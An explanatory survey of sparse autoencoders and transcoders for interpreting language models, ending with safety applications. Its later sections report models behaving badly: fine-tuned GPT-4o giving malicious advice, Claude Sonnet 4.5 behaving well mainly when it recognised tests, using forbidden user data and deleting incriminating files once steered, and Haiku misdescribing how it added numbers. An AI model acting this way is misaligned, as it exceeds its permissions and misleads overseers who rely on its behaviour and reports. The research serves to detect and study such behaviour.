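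Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable for large problems. Bricken and colleagues tried several established approximations before settling on a simpler one, the sparse autoencoder, which can handle billions of activations. They also considered its limited power an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might extract information that the model itself can't access, whereas an autoencoder's encoder does roughly what one of the model's own feed-forward layers could do. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

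### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output by way of some restricted intermediate form. Here the input is an activation h with n entries, and the intermediate form is a list f of m feature strengths, most of them zero. Usually m is several times larger than n. The encoder and decoder are

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec f + b = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b.

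The matrix W_enc has one row of n learned weights per feature, and b_enc has one learned number per feature, which sets how well h must match the row before the feature fires. In effect, each feature has its own linear probe, trained without labels. Column i of the matrix W_dec is feature i's direction, dᵢ. The learned vector b is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The decoder's output, ĥ, is the reconstruction of h, and h − ĥ is the reconstruction error.

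A feature therefore has two vectors, one for detecting it and one for writing it, and they usually differ. Bricken and colleagues found several features for different kinds of base64 text (computer files represented as letters and digits) whose directions were close together. The features' encoder rows were further apart, which helped keep each feature from firing on the others' text.

Training minimises the average over many activations of

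L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term is the sum of the squared entries of the error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ. Only this term pushes the autoencoder to use few features. The directions must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the error by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

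To build their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues ran a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 40 million passages. They saved the neurons' outputs at 250 tokens per passage, for a total of 10 billion activations, and shuffled them to separate neighbouring tokens. They then trained the autoencoder for a million steps. At each step, they computed the loss on a batch of 8,192 activations and adjusted every weight slightly to lower it. Many later dictionaries describe the residual stream instead of neuron outputs.

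Some features stop firing during training and never recover, because a feature that is always zero gets no training signal. Bricken and colleagues checked for these dead features four times and reset each one to point at an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that up to 90% of features could die without countermeasures. They started each encoder row as a copy of its feature's direction and added a loss term that trained dead features to model the remaining reconstruction error. With both changes, only 7% of features died in a dictionary of 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

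After training, the weights stay fixed. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and the encoder turns any new activation into a short list of features.

One of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When the researchers removed the feature while the model processed a passage of Arabic, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic characters. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

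That example was hand-picked. For a broader comparison, one of the researchers graded 162 features and neurons on how well he could explain them, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

### How many features fire, and how strongly

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many features fire, but it also makes the active ones too weak, a bias known as shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is active with true strength s, and the autoencoder assigns it strength f. The loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With s = 1 and λ = 0.2, f is 0.9. Gao and colleagues confirmed this bias in trained autoencoders by fixing which features were active and then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction, which tended to be higher than the ones the autoencoders had assigned.

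*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes gated autoencoders as a response to this bias. These autoencoders use one calculation to choose the active features and another to set their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the first.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the K highest encoder scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is only ‖h − ĥ‖². This removes the shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. But every token gets exactly K features, however simple or complicated it is. A later version, BatchTopK, keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, with an average of K per token, so complicated tokens can use more features.

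*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gave each feature its own learned threshold, θ. Its JumpReLU function leaves a score unchanged if it is above θ and otherwise sets it to zero. The table applies each rule to two made-up tokens, each with four encoder scores.

| Rule | Scores 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8 | Scores 3.0, 0.3, 0.1, −1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 3.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
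| ReLU after lowering every score by 0.5 | 2.5, 0.7, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 3.0, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 |

If the small positive scores are noise, an ordinary ReLU can remove them only by also weakening the real features. TopK keeps one of the noisy scores on the second token. JumpReLU removes all of the noisy scores and leaves the real features at full strength.

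The sparsity penalty for JumpReLU is λ times the number of active features, which is the quantity researchers originally wanted to limit. They had avoided this penalty because it is hard to train with. A tiny change in the threshold θ usually switches no feature on or off, so a single activation usually doesn't show which way to move θ. Across many activations, however, raising θ slightly does switch off a few features whose scores are close to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use those borderline cases to estimate whether the reduction in penalty outweighs the extra error.

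On Google's Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than gated autoencoders and at least as well as TopK autoencoders with the same number of active features. In both human ratings and automated tests, the features from all three methods were about equally easy to interpret.

### Keeping general concepts in the dictionary

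Even with better thresholds, rewarding sparsity favours dictionaries that merge a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose the activation at a comma is p + c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors for punctuation and commas. A dictionary with a separate feature for each incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along p + c reproduces the activation equally well at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ, and under TopK it uses one slot instead of two. Training therefore favours a comma feature that includes the punctuation direction, and a punctuation feature that no longer fires on commas.

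Absorption occurs when a general feature stops firing on a specific case that has its own feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. Anyone using the general feature to find female characters would miss Lily. Larger dictionaries have more room for specialised features, so absorption can get worse as reconstruction improves.

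The remedy is to nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. For a series of sizes, say the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and all 16,000, the loss adds up the errors of separate reconstructions:

L = ‖h − ĥ₁₀₀₀‖² + ‖h − ĥ₄₀₀₀‖² + ‖h − ĥ₁₆₀₀₀‖².

Each reconstruction ĥ uses only the features up to a set number. The first thousand features must reconstruct activations on commas without the later, specialised features, so training favours a general punctuation feature among them that still fires on commas.

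On Gemma 2 2B, this nesting reduced absorption and made it easier to isolate or erase chosen concepts, but it slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that, even with nesting, the same useful features may not reappear when the training run or the sparsity level changes. A separate body of theory addresses whether any training method recovers a model's true directions.

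### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the model computed it. To explain why a feature fires in layer 10, a researcher would need to trace it back through earlier feed-forward layers, where it typically depends on a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a dictionary to stand in for the feed-forward layer. It takes the layer's input, x, and tries to produce the layer's output:

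L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The strengths f are now computed from x, and ŷ is a sum of feature directions as before. The replacement has many more units than the original layer, but only a few are active at once.

This makes connections between layers easy to calculate. Say feature i in an early layer has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer has encoder row eⱼ. Leaving aside rescaling and anything attention does in between, feature i contributes

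fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to feature j's score. If the strength is 2 and the product in brackets is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. Only fᵢ depends on the text. The part in brackets is fixed by the weights, so it holds for every input, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer transcoders for explaining a model's general behaviour.

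Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. A transcoder can still produce the right output using a different computation from the model's, so a circuit traced through it needs checking against the original model.

When a concept persists through many layers, separate transcoders may each learn a copy of it, filling a traced circuit with near-duplicate features. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic researchers used in 2025 to trace computations in a production model, are meant to prevent this. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate output vector for the feed-forward block of that layer and of every later layer. The reconstruction of the fifth layer's feed-forward output, for example, is the sum of contributions from features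 in layers one to five. Training minimises the reconstruction error across all layers at once, plus a sparsity penalty. Cross-layer transcoders are much larger than ordinary ones, because a 32-layer model needs 528 decoder matrices, one for each pair of a reading layer and a writing layer, instead of 32.

### Chunks and conversational turns

All these dictionaries work on one token at a time. A reply of 500 tokens with 100 active features per token gives 50,000 feature strengths to look through, and many of the features concern punctuation, formatting or particular words. Two projects in 2026 tried averaging the activations first.

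Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes averaging the residual stream over each whole user or assistant turn in a conversation and training an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly said 95. The strongest features in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature in the turn-averaged dictionary concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

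Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it was correct 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of averaging activations from the effect of the autoencoder's prediction target. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and run each chunk through the model separately. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of two neighbouring chunks, the Mean-Chunk autoencoder reconstructs μ_A from μ_A, while Cross-Chunk predicts μ_B from μ_A. A passage's subject helps predict the next passage, but its exact wording helps little, which makes features for wording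 less useful to Cross-Chunk. Joint-Chunk does both tasks, but uses only the first half of its dictionary to predict μ_B.

They trained all three on Qwen3.5-9B, along with ordinary dictionaries of the same size. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features stood for a meaning rather than a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. They also tested how well the dictionaries detected backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, after giveaway words such as "wait" had been deleted from the text. Mean-Chunk detected 66% of the cases, and the ordinary dictionaries detected less than 5%.

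Averaging discards where in the text a feature was active. In the Tylenol example, the useful observation was that the reading for danger grew between the dose and the colon before the reply, which a single average over the user's message could not show. Averaged dictionaries are therefore better seen as an addition to ordinary ones than as a replacement.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a researcher can collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they have in common. With thousands or millions of features, researchers have to use a language model to read the texts.

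Bricken and colleagues used Claude 2 in two stages. In the first, they gave it 49 short texts for a feature, with the feature's strength marked on every token, and Claude wrote a brief description of when the feature fires. Ten of the texts came from the strongest cases, 24 came from weaker levels, five were random, and ten contained the same tokens as the strongest cases but in other contexts.

Then, in a new conversation, Claude saw only the feature's description and 60 other texts, and predicted the feature's strength at each token. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true strengths, which is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. Descriptions of features scored substantially higher than descriptions of neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which words a feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. It was right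 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

A feature's label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method rated the label "fires on the word stop" highly, although the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The label has high recall, because it covers every case where the feature fires, but low precision, because it also covers many where the feature doesn't. This error is more serious in large dictionaries, because their features are more specific.

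Looking only at the strongest activations can make a feature or neuron seem more specific than it is. When the Arabic feature fires very weakly, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, and a polysemantic neuron can seem to respond to a single concept if someone reads only its top twenty examples. Bricken and colleagues therefore included weaker activations in both stages.

Even an accurate label may be little evidence of what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. The labels had a higher median score than those for the real model. Many of the features fired on one particular token, which made them very easy to describe. But the descriptions of which words come next were no better than chance, so checking the features' effects revealed a problem that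 checking their inputs had missed.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and recommend treating a feature's label as a hypothesis and trying to disprove it. One way is to test the feature on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the labelled concept but lack the concept itself. For a feature labelled "backtracking", a hard negative could be a sentence asking someone to wait by the entrance, because it contains the typical word "wait" but involves no backtracking. Another way is to check whether the label fits unrelated features equally well. If it does, it is too vague to identify this one.

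### Measuring a dictionary

Three numbers appear in almost every study. The simplest is L0, the average number of active features per activation. The second is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average activation, and both sums run over a set of test activations. The score is 1 if the dictionary reproduces every activation exactly and 0 if it does no better than always outputting the average. Allowing more active features nearly always raises the score, so comparisons are fair only at a similar L0.

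A small error can still matter if it falls along a direction that the model relies on. The third measure is therefore based on how the model's loss changes when ĥ replaces h partway through a run and the remaining layers continue from there. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the replacement lowers that probability from 50% to 40%, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

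Researchers often convert the rise in loss into a share of loss recovered, which compares it with the rise caused by setting the activation to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 3, rises to 3.5 with the reconstruction, and reaches 10 with zeros. The dictionary has recovered 6.5 of the 7 points, or 93%. Bricken and colleagues report 79% for their main dictionary. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues got 98.2% for their GPT-4 dictionary, yet the loss with the reconstruction in place matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

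This error can also contaminate experiments that edit features. If a researcher changes the strengths from f to f′ and gives the model the new reconstruction, its behaviour may change because of the edit or because the reconstruction error went missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

h′ = h + W_dec(f′ − f).

Everything that the dictionary failed to capture then stays in place.

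None of the three numbers measures whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could have a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and leave the model's loss unchanged, but it would be useless as an explanation.

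## What have feature dictionaries found in production models?

The dictionary with the Arabic feature came from a one-layer transformer, and the other early dictionaries also came from small models. Nobody knew whether the method would work on the far larger models that companies deploy. Anthropic published a dictionary with millions of features for one of its production models in May 2024, and OpenAI did the same in June.

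### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Their dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million features fired at all in a sample of 10 million tokens.

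The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones fall on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

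Templeton and colleagues tested the feature's effect by clamping it, which means holding its strength at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped it at ten times the highest strength they had observed, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. No ordinary text produces a value that high, so the test shows what the feature promotes but not how much it matters in normal use.

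A feature for errors in code passed a more varied set of tests. It fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. Clamping it to a high value on correct code made the model output an error message for a nonexistent error. Clamping it to a negative value on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

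The dictionary learned these features without labels, but people still had to find them among millions. Templeton and colleagues mostly wrote a prompt about a concept and looked at which features fired, using further prompts to filter out features for grammar or punctuation. To find a feature for insecure code, they trained a classifier on labelled examples, much as they would have trained a probe. They searched for safety-related features, such as those for deception, flattery and power-seeking, with these concepts already in mind. Having a feature for a given concept isn't surprising in a dictionary this large.

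Steering adds some evidence that the model uses such features. Normally, when a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", Claude replied that it was an old saying. With the flattery feature clamped to five times its maximum, Claude called the user a genius. But the researchers warn that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie, and say their work does not show that any of these features are useful for safety.

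Gao and colleagues trained OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, which has 16 million features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes a feature for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. It fires on passages about toddlers, software and churches that have little vocabulary in common, so a search for particular words would not have found them. Reading these passages is enough to identify the feature without a label. OpenAI adds that many other features fire in no clear pattern.

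Gao and colleagues also checked for concepts they expected to find. They collected 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks and, for each one, looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. These predictions improved as the autoencoder trained, even though its training used no labels. This is good evidence that dictionaries pick up some familiar concepts, but unlike the clamping experiments on Claude, this check doesn't test whether GPT-4 uses them.

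### How to build an attribution graph

A list of active features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much this lowered the score for "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California feature ranked 97th by activation on the prompt, so someone reading a list of the most active features would probably have missed it.

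All five features came from one layer, so the experiment could not establish whether the model used one to compute another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs to trace these connections. They remove the model's feed-forward layers and let the features of a cross-layer transcoder do their work, which gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones.)

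A replacement model that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer and position, and they fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the corrections force this match, it doesn't show that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

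With attention fixed, features affect each other linearly, so each feature's score is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. An earlier feature contributes its strength multiplied by a weight, as in ordinary transcoders, but the weight now also covers routes through attention from one position to another. Suppose a feature for Texas receives 1.5 from a feature for Dallas, 0.4 from an error node and −0.3 from everything else, for a score of 1.6. If its threshold is 1, it fires at strength 1.6, mostly because of the Dallas feature.

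Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph by removing the features and connections that have the least direct or indirect influence on the answer. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and accounts for about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. It still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers label them and group similar ones by hand.

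This kind of graph shows what information attention moved between positions, but not why. Like any circuit traced through transcoders, it also needs checking against the original model.

### Finding Texas on the way to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time, using 30 million features. They say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

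One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. This group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

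Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself by suppressing groups of features or swapping one group for another. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results. To find features for California, they made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

| Change to Haiku's activations | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
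| Suppress the features that promote capitals | Words that are not capitals |
| Suppress Texas and activate California | Sacramento |

Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but left those promoting capitals largely unchanged, as expected from the graph. Some agreement with the graph is automatic, because the method holds activations in the earlier layers at set values during the test. The change in the answer is better evidence, because we would not expect the California features to produce "Sacramento" if Haiku had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

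The researchers had hypothesised the intermediate step before they started looking for it. The dictionary supplied features for Texas without anyone training a probe to recognise states.

Lindsey and colleagues used a similar swap to test whether Haiku's features work across languages. Many of the same features are active when the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and Haiku then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The substitution only worked at about four times the features' natural strength, which makes the result less clear-cut.

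### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model writes one token at a time, they expected Haiku to write most of the line and then look for a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning.

In the graph for a rhyming couplet by Haiku, features on the last word of the first line responded to its sound and activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the next line. Those "rabbit" and "habit" features later contributed to the choice of "rabbit" as the second line's last word. They also contributed to the word "like", through features that typically fire before a comparison.

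To confirm this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both candidate words and added one for "green", which they had found while studying another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" alone, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to lead up to it.

They then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line ended in "light" and Haiku's original second line ended in "night". With "green" added, the second line ended in "verdant green", even though that doesn't rhyme with "light". This is hard to explain if the model chooses its last word only when it reaches the end of the line.

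The poetry result is a better example of discovery than the Dallas case, because the researchers had expected something else. It also reveals something the output doesn't, since the text at the line break contains only the first line. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary lacked the right features for the other poems, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

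Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that helps Haiku compute 36 + 59 by responding to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. More surprisingly, the texts on which it fired included lists of academic references, where nobody had asked for a sum. In one of them, the model was about to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 is from 1960, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

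The graph showed that Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total, working out the last digit separately, and then combining the two. When Haiku was asked how it had added the numbers, its answer instead described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, so its own account would not have revealed this mechanism.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first reported it in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training the model to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health and law. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

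To find out why car advice had this effect, the researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the model's activations. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most increased malicious or unethical answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

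The most effective of these ranked tenth by how much its strength rose. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Many of the other nine involve sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of satirical bad advice.

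Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers like those of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the model more likely to produce the bad examples it is fine-tuned on, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other habits.

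Some evidence for this explanation doesn't depend on the dictionary. The researchers also trained versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding wrong answers. In their reasoning, these models sometimes described themselves as having a different persona, such as a "bad boy".

The average change in the feature's strength also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study's comparison. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on their test for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was more sensitive than the test, but a model trained on 5% bad data may never have become dangerous.

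A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on the main test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

Neither the dictionary nor the ranking was designed to find personas, so this was a discovery. But it helped a lot that the researchers knew about the misbehaviour and used it to choose their prompts and select their ten features. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone reading those 100 labels might have become suspicious, but to confirm the suspicion by steering, they would still have needed to know which behaviour to measure. The researchers call this a relatively straightforward case, partly because the fine-tuning was brief and the bad behaviour was easy to detect.

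### Audits of Claude before release

Developers want to find problems like these before they release a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model in 2025, describes an audit that used dictionary features. The model behaved very well in tests but often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic wanted to know whether it would behave as well if it did not recognise the tests.

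The auditors trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through post-training. They then ranked features by how much more active they were in the final version than in an early one on tests of misbehaviour. Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and AI safety were among the ten largest increases on at least one test. On one set of artificial scenarios, the auditors used only activations from the prompts, so the increases there could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

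The comparison turned up these four features without anyone specifying them in advance, but people had to use judgement to pick them from rankings that also included features for colons in data files and other formatting. The auditors found six more features by searching for ones related to fiction, simulations and tests. They also made four directions without the dictionary, using pairs of contrasting prompts such as "fictional scenario" and "real scenario".

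They then suppressed each of the 14 directions while the model worked through scenarios that tempted it to misbehave.

| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, without suppression | Misaligned actions, without suppression | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
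| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the artificial temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the auditors suppressed ten random features at the same strength. This changed how often the model mentioned tests by less and never led to a misaligned action, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering.

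The feature for fake or suspicious content had one of the strongest effects in a separate set of 50 longer, automated audits. In one audit, the model was supposed to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature suppressed, it used the data and noted that doing so broke the rules.

Suppressing a direction shows how it can affect the model's behaviour, but not whether it explains how the model normally behaves. To test that, Anthropic collected 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version, ten for each of 100 prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the strength of the four features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance, so the features account for at most a small part of the variation. The auditors also couldn't rule out that some directions combine recognising tests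 with ethical concepts, in which case suppressing them would weaken both.

The dictionary therefore provided only part of the evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. One of the most striking transcripts, in which the model deleted incriminating files, came from suppressing a direction made from a pair of prompts, not a dictionary feature.

By 2026, Anthropic was also using features to monitor training. *Section 4b*, a web summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that sampled transcripts during post-training. The auditors chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and cheating on tasks. The system selected transcripts where these features reached the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. One flagged episode involved a feature for strategic manipulation.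 *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same site, also lists features for avoiding suspicion and for guilt over wrongdoing.

This search covered only known concerns, so it would miss a problem for which nobody had chosen a feature. A threshold at the 99th percentile also flags some transcripts no matter how well a model behaves. Auditors can use the features to decide which transcripts to read first, but the evidence of misbehaviour has to come from what the model did in them.

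### Public dictionaries for open models

Outside researchers can't repeat most of these experiments, because they have neither the models' weights nor the dictionaries. In 2024, OpenAI released dictionaries for the much smaller GPT-2 small, but only a feature viewer for GPT-4.

More is available for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The interpretability company Goodfire has released sparse autoencoders for larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, though for far fewer layers.

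Open models also make it possible to check findings from production models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. As in GPT-4o, features for jailbreak personas and sarcasm became stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. When the researchers steered a normal model with a single feature, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents from an open training set for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the personas come from the text on which models first train.

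## How much of a model does a dictionary leave out?

Every dictionary used in these discoveries fails to reproduce part of the activations it describes. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues report an average error of 21.7% for the 30-million-feature transcoder used to study Haiku's poems. These percentages measure the size of the missing part, but its size is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

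### A small error and a large loss

In the best-known case, Gao and colleagues measured a GPT-4 dictionary that recovered 98.2% of the loss but left the model no better at prediction than one trained with 10% of its computing power. A made-up example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.1 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, and reaches 7.5 when those activations are all set to zero. The dictionary has recovered 5.4 of the 5.5 points, or 98.2%. The rise from 2.0 to 2.1 corresponds to a drop in the probability given to the right token from about 13.5% to about 12.2%. Language models improve slowly as developers use more computing power for training, so going from 2.1 back to 2.0 could easily take ten times as much.

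The 10% figure is based on next-token loss, so it doesn't show which abilities GPT-4 lost. It also covers only one layer, about five-sixths of the way through the model, and passages of 64 tokens. Explaining the whole model would require dictionaries at every layer, and their errors would build up.

The result dates from 2024, and some later dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a matching improvement in the model's predictions. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK, but that comparing it with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B gave mixed results for the rise in loss.

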